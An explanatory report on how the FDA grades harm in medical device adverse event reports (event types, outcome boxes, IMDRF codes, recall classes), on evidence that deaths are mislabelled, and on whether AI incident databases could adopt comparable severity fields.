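# How the FDA grades harm from medical devices, and whether AI incident databases should do the same

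## What are MedWatch, MAUDE and AI incident databases, and what is a severity field for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers and diagnostic software. When a device may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has failed in a way that could do so if it happened again, the manufacturer has to tell the agency. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties. The FDA calls each of these notices a "medical device report" (MDR), or device report for short. MedWatch is the programme that collects the reports, using Form 3500 for voluntary reports and Form 3500A for mandatory ones. MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) is the database where the public has been able to read them since 1999.

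AI incident databases do a similar job for artificial intelligence, with far fewer resources. They collect reports of harm in which an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a tool that helps a tax office pick out suspected fraudsters, may have played a part. To tell which of two incidents was worse, or whether AI does more serious harm in hospitals than in banks, readers need each record to have a severity grade that means the same thing in every setting. The FDA has device reports going back to 1984, so it has had a long time to learn what goes wrong when people label harm. How much of its method would carry over to AI is an open question.

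### The path of a device report

Suppose an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, runs too fast and a hospital patient dies. The hospital is a "device user facility", as are nursing homes, outpatient clinics and surgical centres, so it must report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital sends the report only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it cannot tell who made the pump. If the pump fails but nobody is harmed, the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page lists no duty for the hospital to report, although the nurse who noticed, a patient or a relative may still do so on Form 3500.

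The hospital has ten work days to report a death, according to *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a guide for device companies. Section 803.30 of the FDA's reporting rule applies the same limit to serious injuries.

A manufacturer's reporting deadline runs from the day it learns of the event from any source, including a phone call from the family. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the company 30 calendar days to report if the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if the malfunction happened again. The company must also investigate the event, evaluate its cause, seek any information the hospital left out and explain any gaps that remain. It must report facts that arrive later in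 a supplementary report within a month, according to the FDA's *Attachment C*, an older summary of the rules.

The company also need not report the death if an autopsy shows that the patient died of cancer and the pump had nothing to do with it. Someone with the right training (a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer) must have reached that conclusion on reasonable and documented grounds. That person may be an employee or a hired consultant.

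The 30-day deadline shortens to five work days when the event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

| Who | What they report, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and reportable malfunctions, to the FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 work days in urgent cases |
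| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries, to the FDA and the manufacturer; malfunctions, to the manufacturer | 30 days |
| User facility (hospital, nursing home, clinic) | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |
| Distributor | Nothing, but it must keep records of incidents | None |
| Health professional, patient, consumer | Whatever they choose, to the FDA | None |

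Manufacturers and importers must file reports electronically, while hospitals may still file on paper, according to the FDA's *eMDR* page. Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets, private medical details and anything that identifies the reporter or the hospital.

The public then sees one record per reporter. If a hospital, an importer, a manufacturer and a nurse all report the same death involving a pump, the FDA's *MDR Data Files* will contain four records of it. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year, and its master file has about 23.6 million records up to the end of 2025, so counting each record as a separate event can produce large errors. A company that files a report can still deny that its device contributed to the harm, as the FDA notes in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

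### From MAUDE to AEMS in 2026

The FDA began to change where it publishes these reports on 11 March 2026, when it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency wanted a single platform in place of its seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food, tobacco and other products, which together handled about six million reports a year. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) points out that AEMS is the FDA's older drug database, renamed and enlarged. At launch it included reports on drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, and the FDA promised to add device reports by the end of May.

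That date slipped, and the FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, a notice to companies that file electronically, set the switch for device reports for 27 July, after a planned five-day outage. Chen, writing on 4 June, describes the MAUDE data as already moved, which seems to conflict with the FDA's schedule. It is not certain that the July switch happened. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), which lists news from its device centre, has no announcement up to 25 November that the move was complete or that MAUDE had closed. MAUDE data was certainly still in use after the planned date, since The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) on 18 August. openFDA, the agency's public data feed, also still carried device reports in an update of 8 September. The FDA may have made the switch without announcing it and left MAUDE running alongside the new system.

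The move from MAUDE to AEMS changes very little for the people who report. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized*, found no change in what companies must submit, apart from some country codes and event codes that the electronic system will stop accepting. The format of the reports and the address they go to stay the same. People who read the reports should notice more of a difference. A MAUDE search reaches back ten years and returns at most 500 records, whereas AEMS has charts, a longer history and near-daily updates. The reports themselves are unchanged, and the FDA still warns that AEMS contains duplicates, that nobody has verified the reports, and that a report does not prove the product caused the harm.

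### AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the best documented of these collections. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by people who have worked on the database for years, defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors at nonprofit and academic bodies read third-party accounts, largely press reports, and group those about the same event. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a project called AIAAIC run similar monitors, each with its own methods. Hardly anyone is legally required to report to these databases. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious" incidents, but those go to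 national authorities.

In the pump case, the manufacturer must open up the machine, look for the cause and send in the result, but usually nobody has to do this for an AI incident. The AIID also covers very different kinds of incident, including self-driving car crashes, deepfakes, biased translations and disinformation campaigns. One entry concerns the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues find it hard to say when that incident began or ended, or whether it was one incident or one for each family. A single AIID record can therefore cover harm to a great many families, whereas in MAUDE one death can fill four records. A severity grade will mean little until somebody has decided what the record covers.

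### Severity, likelihood, urgency and threshold

A severity field in an incident record shows how bad the harm was. The closest equivalent in a device report is the event type (death, serious injury, malfunction or other), and the report also has more detailed codes. Some AI incident databases have no severity scale, and the rest use scales of different kinds.

People often confuse severity with likelihood, urgency and the reporting threshold. The reporting threshold is the least harm that makes a report compulsory. If the infusion pump gives an overdose that leaves a patient drowsy for an hour, the harm falls below the FDA's threshold and the hospital does not have to report it. A reader can infer from the existence of a compulsory report only that the harm was at least as bad as the threshold, or might have been.

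Likelihood is about what could happen if a malfunction recurred. When a pump runs too fast but a nurse catches it within seconds, nobody is harmed. The manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA's guidance includes malfunctions where the chance of such an outcome is "not remote", which is a lower bar than "likely" suggests. A malfunction report is therefore partly a forecast, unlike a death report, which is an allegation about something that has already happened.

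Urgency is how fast somebody has to act, and a less severe event can be more urgent. An editor who sorted events by reporting deadline could therefore put a fault that has hurt nobody above a death. If a patient dies because one pump fell off a trolley and cracked, the manufacturer may well have the full 30 days to report it. A software fault in every pump of the same model may have to be reported within five work days, even if nobody has been hurt yet, because the company has to fix thousands of pumps before one of them kills a patient.

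If a single score combines how severe an injury is with how many more people will suffer it, later readers can't recover either one. A 4 out of 5 could mean a grave injury that will never recur or a mild one that thousands of people will suffer next week.

### What people do with severity grades

Triage is the least demanding use of a severity field. An analyst with two thousand new reports needs to know which to open first, and a rough order is enough, even if a colleague would set the boundaries between severity levels differently.

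Tracking trends is harder because the grades have to keep the same meaning over time. If editors start to use "serious" more loosely, a later rise in serious harm may come from their grading rather than from the machines. Comparing two products, such as rival pumps, requires grades that mean the same thing at both manufacturers, and each manufacturer has reasons to prefer the milder label. Comparing sectors adds a difficulty that the FDA mostly avoids. Its reporters grade bodily injuries, such as broken hips and burns, which are at least the same kind of harm, while AI incidents also include lost savings and false accusations.

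The FDA itself endorses using device reports only for something close to triage, which is looking for signs of trouble. It warns against using them to estimate how often harm occurs, track such rates over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are wrong, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. Even events that companies do report can be left out of the count. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found an undercount of nearly 12,000 events, because manufacturers had marked reports that summarised several events as if they covered one. A severity field cannot fix these problems, because it grades only the harm that is in a record.

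### Comparable across sectors

A severity field is comparable across sectors if the same grade means the same amount of harm, whoever assigned it and wherever the harm happened.

A grade should mean the same thing whoever assigned it, so two trained editors who grade the pump death or the benefits scandal independently should choose the same grade. So should a manufacturer and a hospital, although one of them has more to lose. The grade should also mean the same thing wherever the harm happened. If grade 3 means a permanent injury in medicine, then grade 3 in finance has to mean a loss about as bad as a permanent injury, and someone has to specify how large a loss that is and for whom.

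A severity field can meet either demand without meeting the other. Suppose hospitals use "serious" for any injury that needs surgery, banks use it for any loss above $1,000, and everyone applies the local definition correctly. Agreement within each sector would be perfect, but a table comparing serious harms in medicine with serious harms in finance would be meaningless. Or suppose a committee writes a scale on which injuries and losses are comparable, but the editors who use it disagree about half the cases. The data they produce would still not be comparable.

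A severity field that met both requirements would let a reader say that a particular misdiagnosis was about as bad as a particular wrongful arrest. But it would not be enough to show whether AI does more harm in clinics or in police stations, because that comparison also requires knowing how much of the harm people report in each place and how often they use AI there.

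## How does the FDA grade the severity of harm?

The FDA has no single scale for the severity of harm. A device report records severity in the event type, in tick boxes for the patient's outcome, and in codes for the effect on the patient's health. The agency also sorts recalls into three classes by the danger a product poses, whether or not it has hurt anyone. These scales overlap, and the meaning of "serious" varies between them.

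Suppose a patient uses an infusion pump at home and it runs too fast. She becomes drowsy and confused, and a hospital admits her for two nights of observation. Her life is never in danger, she needs no treatment, and she recovers completely. Whether this counts as a serious injury depends on which part of the form one reads.

### Event type

The event type is the coarsest of the grades, and the manufacturer enters it in section H1 of Form 3500A. The legal definition behind it is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), at section 803.3. An injury or illness is serious if it meets any one of these conditions:

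- it is life-threatening;
- it permanently impairs a body function or permanently damages a body structure;
- it makes medical or surgical intervention necessary to prevent such permanent impairment or damage.

"Permanent" means irreversible, and the rule leaves out trivial impairment or damage.

A serious injury in this sense can be permanent, such as the loss of a leg, but it doesn't have to leave any lasting harm. A patient whose heart stops for a minute has had a serious injury, even if she leaves hospital a week later in perfect health. So has a patient whose surgeon removes a broken catheter tip before it can permanently damage an artery. That injury is serious because of the harm the surgeon prevented.

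The woman with the pump did not have a serious injury under the law, because her life was not in danger, she suffered no permanent damage, and her doctors did not have to prevent any. But most people who spent two nights in hospital because of a faulty machine would probably call their injury serious.

Her case may still reach the FDA as a malfunction. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on its label, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. The manufacturer has to report the malfunction if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, in that device or a similar one the manufacturer sells. A pump that overdoses people would very likely meet this standard.

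The label "malfunction" doesn't indicate how much harm the first event caused, because this test grades the possible harm from a second one. The label would apply to the woman's case, which put her in hospital for two nights, and also to a pump that a technician found running fast on a workbench with no patient in the room.

Minor injuries have no event type of their own. If a device bruises someone and could not plausibly do anything worse, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it. If the device could plausibly kill the next person, the manufacturer files a malfunction report. Of the four event types (death, serious injury, malfunction and other), only death and serious injury are levels of harm.

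Assigning an event type also requires very little proof. Under section 803.3, it is enough that the device "may have been a factor" in the death or injury. Under *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), FDA's guidance for companies, opinions as well as facts can make an event reportable. Companies should also file a separate report on each suspect device, so a company that makes both a pump and its tubing, and cannot tell which contributed to a death, should file two reports.

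### The outcome boxes

Section B2 of the same form asks what happened to the patient. The reporter ticks every box that applies. FDA's *General Instructions* (2025) for the form explain when to tick each one:

| Box in section B2 | When a reporter should tick it for a device |
|---|---|
| Death | The patient died as an outcome of the event, or the cause of death is unknown |
| Life-threatening | The patient was at substantial risk of dying at the time, or use of the device might have led to death |
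| Hospitalization | The event led to a hospital admission or a longer stay |
| Disability or permanent damage | The event substantially disrupted the person's ability to carry on normal life |
| Congenital anomaly or birth defect | Exposure before conception or during pregnancy may have harmed the child |
| Required intervention | Treatment was necessary to prevent permanent impairment or damage |
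| Other serious or important medical events | No other box fits, but the event may endanger the patient and may call for treatment to prevent one of the other outcomes |

This block of the form has a box for hospitalization, but the legal definition of serious injury that the instructions quote on the same page does not include it. No later amendment has added it. eCFR's *If I am an importer, what information must I submit* (2026), which gives the text in force in July 2026, lists three outcomes that count as serious injury in this block: life-threatening injury, permanent impairment or damage, and injury that requires intervention to prevent permanent impairment.

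The mismatch probably arises because companies also use Form 3500A for drugs, biological products, cosmetics and human tissue, and other FDA rules do count a hospital stay. The criteria for tissue products cover medical or surgical intervention, "including hospitalization". Another FDA rule, outside the device regulations, defines a "serious adverse event" as one with any of several outcomes, including inpatient hospitalization and birth defects.

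So the woman with the pump has the hospitalization box ticked on her report but no serious injury under the device rule. An analyst who counted every ticked box as a serious injury would get a higher total for the pump than one who went by event type, though both would be following an FDA document correctly.

For the hospitalization box, an admission counts even if the patient goes home the same day, but an emergency room visit without an admission does not count by itself. Under the instructions, the reporter should check such a visit against the other boxes. Two patients with the same symptoms could therefore have different boxes ticked because one hospital admits people more readily.

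Because a reporter can tick several boxes, B2 records the types of harm but gives no overall grade. Death is worse than anything else on the list, but it is harder to say whether a month in hospital with a full recovery is worse than a permanent partial loss of hearing. The instructions do not rank the boxes, so anyone who wants a single number has to rank them.

The boxes in section B2 describe the harm to a single patient, which would be a useful feature in any incident database. The FDA wants a separate form for each patient. When one device hurts several patients at the same time, a hospital may file one full form and attach shorter ones, but each attachment still has its own section B2. The severity grade therefore doesn't rise with the number of people hurt.

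### The health-impact codes

The most detailed grades come from a shared set of codes maintained by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, including the FDA, that tries to make their rules match. The codes are divided into seven groups, and the F group describes the consequences of an event for the person affected. Each FDA code corresponds to exactly one IMDRF code, according to the agency's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* (2026). FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* (2026) states that anyone who files a mandatory device report must include at least one health-impact code.

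The "person affected" can be someone other than the person being treated. IMDRF (2026), a February guide to choosing the codes, defines "patient" to include users, operators and anyone else the event affects. For example, a nurse's electric shock from a pump can also be given a health-impact code.

PMDA's *Annex F 日本語訳*, a Japanese translation by Japan's device regulator, gives the definitions from the 2022 release of the codes. The release notes from IMDRF (2026) list changes to 13 of the F codes, but none to the codes in this table:

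| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F02 | Death | Life has ended |
| F08 | Hospitalization | Harm from the device led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| F0801 | Intensive care | The patient had to enter intensive care or stay there longer |
| F11 | Non-serious injury, illness or impairment | Minor harm that needs little or no intervention |
| F12 | Serious injury, illness or impairment | Severe harm that requires hospitalization or medical intervention |
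| F24 | Insufficient health impact information | The reporter knows too little to classify the outcome |
| F26 | No health consequences or impact | The event caused no apparent harm |

The code numbers are labels and do not rank outcomes by severity. Death is F02, a delayed diagnosis is F04 and no harm is F26. The list also mixes outcomes with treatments and mishaps, with codes for an amputation, an extra X-ray, a longer operation and a missed dose. A few codes cover harm that has not happened yet. F20 is for an imminent risk of death or serious injury to several people that calls for prompt action, so it combines severity, likelihood and urgency.

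"Serious" has yet another meaning in F12. Its definition mentions hospitalization, which the legal definition omits, and one of its narrower codes covers temporary impairment, which the translation defines as a reversible worsening of health. The legal definition requires irreversible harm, a threat to life, or an intervention that prevented irreversible harm. A severe but reversible illness that put someone in hospital could therefore be coded F12 without being a serious injury in law. The case of the woman with the pump would be coded F08, and perhaps also F12 if the reporter thought her confusion severe enough. IMDRF asks reporters to "strive for consistency" with the form's other outcome fields but gives no rule for converting between them.

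Under the guide, reporters should code only the serious injury when an event causes both a minor and a serious one, even though both terms apply. If a pump falls on a patient, breaking his hip and bruising his arm, the reporter should code the broken hip but not the bruise. This keeps the grade tied to the worst harm, so a report doesn't look milder because it lists small injuries too. As a result, the codes do not record everything that happened to the patient.

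Reporters may still use several F codes together as long as none of them implies another, but this rule makes the data harder to search. In one of the guide's worked examples, doctors replace an implanted defibrillator because electrical noise has disturbed its readings. The patient is stable and has no symptoms. The example uses F1905, for the revision or replacement of a device, and leaves out F12 because the guide already treats such a replacement as serious. A person who knows the rule can infer that the case is serious, but a simple count of F12 codes would miss it.

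Choosing between F11 and F12 also takes some judgment. In another example, a woman's powered wheelchair goes over a kerb and throws her out. She has bruises and a cut, and a hospital treats her with stitches. The guide codes this as F11, non-serious injury, together with F23, unexpected medical intervention. F12 also mentions medical intervention, so the choice depends on whether stitches are "minimal" treatment. Most clinicians would agree that they are, but the definition does not specify this.

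### "None" and "unknown"

In two of the guide's examples, an alarm fails. In the first, a patient monitor loses its signal and shows a visual warning but reportedly makes no sound. The patient is not harmed, so the code is F26. In the second, a large gap of air in a dialysis line passes a sensor that should have set off the alarm. The effect on the patient is unknown, so the code is F24.

If both reports had an empty field instead, a reader could not tell whether the event was harmless, its outcome was unknown, or somebody forgot to finish the form. IMDRF says it has codes for missing information to show that the reporter has not overlooked the field. Merging "unknown" with "none" would be worse than leaving the field empty, because every event that nobody followed up would then count as harmless.

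Section B2 has no box for "no harm" or "unknown", and under the general instructions, reporters should leave a section blank if the information is unknown, unavailable or not applicable. A blank B2 could therefore mean either that there was no harm or that the outcome is unknown, an ambiguity that F24 and F26 are meant to prevent.

Codes for missing information allow a report to be complete but tell the reader almost nothing. The guide says that a manufacturer can submit a fully and correctly coded report when it knows only the name of the device. Reporters should update the codes as they learn more, and the guide bars the "not yet available" codes for the investigation from final reports. It sets no such limit on F24, so "unknown" can be permanent. Sometimes that is reasonable, since the patient in the dialysis case may never learn whether the air had any effect.

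Reporters should not use F26 if they have coded any clinical signs or symptoms, or if the event delayed treatment, lengthened surgery or led to extra medical intervention. In one example, a balloon catheter will not deflate inside a patient, and the surgeon has to pierce it with a wire. There was no injury, according to the report, but the event is coded as a changed procedure and a longer operation, without F26. The guide is less strict in its example of a surgical lamp whose arm breaks. It combines F26 with F2301, for an additional device, although F2301 belongs under the heading of unexpected medical intervention. This is presumably because a replacement lamp was not considered an intervention on the patient.

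F27 is for problems found when no patient or patient sample is present, such as during cleaning or maintenance. This separates events that could not have hurt a patient from those that could have but didn't. A pump that fails on the workbench gets F27, while one that fails during treatment without causing harm gets F26. The 2026 release revised F27, and the guide now calls it "Problem identified during non-clinical procedure", though the FDA's coding page still used the name "No Patient Involvement" in April.

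There is also a code, F29, for "Death not related to reported adverse event". In one example of its use, a patient collapses and someone applies an automatic defibrillator, which correctly finds that a shock would not help. The patient dies, and the manufacturer finds nothing wrong with the device. Before F29, such a report might have recorded both a death and "no health consequences".

F29 exists because the health-impact codes require more evidence than the other fields. Under the guide, reporters should code a harm only if they can confirm its link to the device. The event type requires only a possible link, and reporters should tick the death box in B2 even when the cause of death is unknown. If a patient dies while connected to a pump and nobody can establish why, a reporter who follows the guide strictly might select "death" as the event type and tick the death box in B2, but leave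 out F02, the health-impact code for death. The fields would then be inconsistent even for death, which should be the easiest outcome to grade.

The codes and the reporting instructions also conflict on pregnancy loss. The 2022 codes put the death of a fetus in the womb under F02, but the instructions for B2 tell reporters not to tick the death box for a miscarriage, and those for section A tell them to name the mother as the patient.

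### Recall classes

Reporters assign the event types, boxes and codes, but when a company recalls a device, the FDA itself judges the severity of harm and assigns the recall a class. Under its recall regulation, 21 CFR 7.3, Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious adverse health consequences or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or that have a remote probability of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause harm.

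Each class combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The FDA's rule on corrections and removals in the eCFR does the same, defining "risk to health" partly as "a reasonable probability" of serious harm. The meaning of "serious" changes again in the FDA's rules on monitoring devices after sale, also in the eCFR, which define "serious adverse health consequences" to include permanent or long-term injuries. A back injury that took two years to heal would fit that definition, but might not count as a serious injury in a device report.

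The FDA assigns the recall classes, which removes one source of bias because a manufacturer cannot choose the mildest class for its own recall. But a recall class cannot serve as a severity grade for an event. A software fault in every pump could lead to a Class I recall before it has hurt any patients, while a pump that has killed someone could end up in Class II if the FDA judged a second death to be a remote possibility. Class II also does not distinguish a product that causes temporary nausea in many people from one that might, very rarely, kill someone.

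### An AI system that misses pneumonia

The last of the 20 worked examples in the IMDRF guide concerns AI. A hospital uses software that examines chest X-rays for early signs of pneumonia and moves suspected cases up the queue for review. The software fails to flag a 73-year-old patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. Diagnosis and treatment come late, and the patient gets so much worse that they need intensive care.

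Investigators find that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had learned to treat certain cloudy patterns common in people with COPD as normal variation. The fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

The guide codes the case as follows:

| Group | Codes in the example |
|---|---|
| Device problem (A) | A090803, false negative result |
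| Component (G) | G02008, computer software |
| Type of investigation (B) | B24, event history log review; B15, analysis of information from the user or a third party |
| Findings (C) | C1010, AI training or validation problem |
| Conclusion (D) | D19, cause traced to the AI training or validation process |
| Signs and symptoms (E) | E0733, pneumonia |
| Health impact (F) | F13, misdiagnosis or misclassification; F04, delay to diagnosis; F05, delay to treatment; F30, disease progression; F07, exacerbation of an existing condition |

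The twelve codes are a very good account of what went wrong. A reader learns from them that software missed a disease, that the training process was at fault, and that the patient was diagnosed and treated late.

The codes are much less informative about how badly the patient fared. None of the guide's five health-impact codes records that the patient was in hospital, needed intensive care or had a serious injury, although a code exists for each (F08, F0801 and F12). Readers can't infer these facts from the five codes either, because a disease can progress, or an existing condition can worsen, by a little or a lot. E0733, the code for pneumonia, doesn't show the severity of the harm, because pneumonia can be mild or fatal and this patient had it before the software made its mistake.

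The omission is at least partly deliberate. The guide warns before its examples that "the severity of the actual event is not considered" and that the codes follow the text of each report. But the text of this report mentions intensive care, and the guide quotes that sentence beside the five codes. None of the 20 examples uses F02, F08 or F12, and the only injury with an explicit severity grade is the wheelchair user's, which is coded F11. A search of the examples for graded injuries would therefore find her bruises and cut but miss the patient in intensive care.

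A real report to the FDA would also show severity in other fields. The event type would almost certainly be serious injury, since pneumonia that requires intensive care is usually life-threatening. In field B2, the reporter would tick hospitalization and probably life-threatening too. The guide fills in neither field because it covers only the IMDRF codes. A reader with only those codes could not tell this patient from one who coughed at home for a few extra days and recovered.

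## How reliable are the severity labels in device reports?

Reporters often file deaths under another event type, even though death should be the easiest harm to label. Most of the evidence comes from *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021), which compared the event type on each report with the reporter's written account of what happened.

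### Deaths under other labels

The team searched the text of MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases that suggest a death, such as "patient died", "patient expired" and, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, "fatal outcome". The search flagged 290,141 reports. Reporters had labelled 151,145 of these as deaths. The other 139,000 or so were labelled as injury, malfunction or other, or had no label.

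A phrase search produces false positives, because a report can mention a death that never happened or someone else's death. The researchers therefore read a random sample of 1,000 matching reports that lacked the death label. In 23% of them (95% confidence interval, 20% to 25%), the report said that the patient had died. Applied to all such reports, that rate gives about 31,552 reports of deaths under the wrong label.

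It's easy to misread the 23%. ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, gives it as the share of deaths that reporters mislabelled. It is actually the share of flagged, non-death reports that turned out to describe a death. To get the share of deaths that reporters mislabelled, one has to divide the 31,552 by all the reports of deaths, including the correctly labelled ones:

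31,552 / (31,552 + 151,145) ≈ 17%

If every account of a patient's death belonged under "death", about one in six reports of a death (17%) had the wrong label. That is a large assumption, and the FDA disputes it. The 17% could also be too low, because the search missed any death that the reporter described in unusual words or left out of the account. The figure counts reports, not people, so one death may appear several times.

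The flagged reports also came disproportionately from a few products. Ventricular assist devices, pumps that help a failing heart, accounted for 13.3% of them, and a concentrate used in kidney dialysis for another 8.7%. People who depend on these products are often very ill and may die for reasons unrelated to the device. The rate of mislabelling could be quite different for other devices, such as insulin pumps.

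MassDevice's *Study Abbott Edwards may have mislabeled hundreds of patient deaths* describes an earlier research letter in the same journal, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, that reached a similar conclusion about common cardiac devices. The letter's count of deaths excluded reports with unclear accounts, which should have kept the total down. But the two studies are not independent, because both used tools from Device Events, a company that sells searches of FDA data, and its founder, the former FDA analyst Madris Kinard (previously Madris Tomes), worked on both. She has a commercial interest in showing that the FDA's labels are poor, although anyone can check the public reports.

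Language models can now check labels without a list of phrases. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a system that reads the text of every device report and assigns a new event type under the FDA's instructions, without seeing the manufacturer's choice. This method can catch labels that are too severe as well as too mild, whereas Lalani and colleagues looked only for deaths that reporters had labelled as something else. A mismatch between the system's label and the manufacturer's doesn't prove that the manufacturer was wrong, because the written account may be incomplete.

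Labels can also overstate the harm a device did. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on devices that use AI. Only two had the event type "death", and both concerned the same blood glucose monitor. In one case, a woman had called the company about her husband's death, which turned out to have nothing to do with the monitor. In the other, the user had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the device had played a part. Two reports are far too few to estimate an error rate.

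Even correct death labels can rest on very different evidence, and the label alone doesn't show the difference. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, a study of devices that treat the body with heat and other physical energy, found death reports based on calls by consumers, allegations about house fires and a claim that an injury had set off a chain of events.

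### Why a death gets the wrong label

Manufacturers choose most of the labels. They filed more than 95% of the reports that Lalani and colleagues examined. The researchers saw a possible conflict of interest, since a company has reason to prefer "malfunction" to "death", and some companies may well choose labels for that reason. But in all of these reports the written account mentions the death, and a company determined to hide it would probably have left it out. Carelessness and honest disagreement about the rules probably explain a good part of the mislabeling.

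A label can also be wrong because the company learned of the harm after filing its report. Suppose a hospital tells a manufacturer that an infusion pump ran too fast, and the company files a malfunction report. Two weeks later, the company learns that the patient died. Under the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, it should send a supplementary report that changes the event type to death. If an employee adds the death to the written account but forgets to change the event type, the report will describe a death but still be labeled "malfunction".

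Under the guidance, the company should also make a "good faith effort" to find out what happened to the patient, including at least one written request for information. If the hospital doesn't reply, the label may stay at "malfunction" permanently.

Reports are hardest to label when it is unclear whether the device contributed to a death. For example, a man with severe heart failure might die on Thursday after his heart pump sounded a false alarm on Monday. If the manufacturer has good grounds to believe that the alarm played no part, it can file a malfunction report that mentions his death. If nobody knows why he died, the manufacturer should label the report "death". The two reports might be worded almost identically, so a researcher who reads them years later may not be able to tell which label was right.

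Some errors are mistakes in filling out the form. The FDA's list of common problems includes reports with no event type, reports with several, and reports whose event type conflicts with the patient outcome in another section. When a malfunction may have contributed to a death, the manufacturer should mark only "death". It should never use the "other" box, because the rule does not require reports of any other type of event. Filing a death under "other" is therefore a mistake, whatever the manufacturer thinks caused the death.

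These errors would matter less if every company made them at the same rate. If each company mislabelled 17% of the deaths involving its devices, the totals would be too low, but companies could still be compared. But suppose two pumps are each involved in 100 deaths, and one manufacturer mislabels 5 of them while the other mislabels 30. The database would show 95 deaths for the first pump and 70 for the second, so the pump whose maker mislabelled more deaths would look safer.

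### The FDA's answer

The FDA says that a report that mentions a death doesn't necessarily belong in the death category. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that an analyst has to consider the whole report, any later supplements and the context in which the word "death" appears. In a statement that ICIJ quotes, the agency said that many of the disputed reports concerned Class III devices (the FDA's highest-risk class), whose users may be at high risk of dying from their underlying illness. It also asked the researchers for the disputed reports so that it could assess them itself.

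The instructions for FDA Form 3500A tell reporters not to tick the death box if the patient died while using the product but nobody suspected a connection. Lalani and colleagues used a broader test, counting reports in which the account said the patient had died, so some of their 31,552 reports may have the correct label.

It is hard to believe that all of them do. The instructions require manufacturers to check the death box for every unexplained death, so they need a reason to leave it empty. A patient's severe illness is not much of a reason by itself, because a faulty device can kill someone who was already close to death. Resolving the dispute would require a second reading of the sample that separates deaths with a documented other cause from unexplained deaths. Without it, 17% is best treated as the share of reported deaths that a search by event type would miss, not as a measured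 rate of rule-breaking.

The label matters because it affects who reads the report. MD+DI (2016), another trade publication, reported Kinard's account that the FDA looks at deaths first and may take weeks or months to reach injuries and malfunctions. The same article cites a 2010 report by a government inspector general that found the system picked one malfunction report in ten at random for review. The FDA told MedTech Dive in 2021 that it reviews all device reports. Lalani and colleagues say that only deaths get a routine review. These accounts can all be true only if the agency's practice changed after 2010, or if it uses "review" to mean something less than a person reading the report.

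### Agreement beyond chance

A severity label should match the written account, and two people who read the same account should also choose the same grade. The simplest measure of this consistency, the percentage of cases on which they agree, can be high even when the graders are barely paying attention.

The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

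kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors each label 100 reports and agree on 80. Both use "malfunction" for about 82 reports and "injury" for the rest. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 70 reports anyway (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70). That leaves 30 reports on which skill could have made a difference, and they gained only 10 of those:

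kappa = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the names that many researchers still use for the values in between. They called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

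Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot for device reports because one label is so common. In the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues examined, 90.9% were malfunctions, 8.9% injuries and 0.2% deaths. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 83% of the time. Agreement of 90% sounds excellent, but it would give a kappa of only about 0.40.

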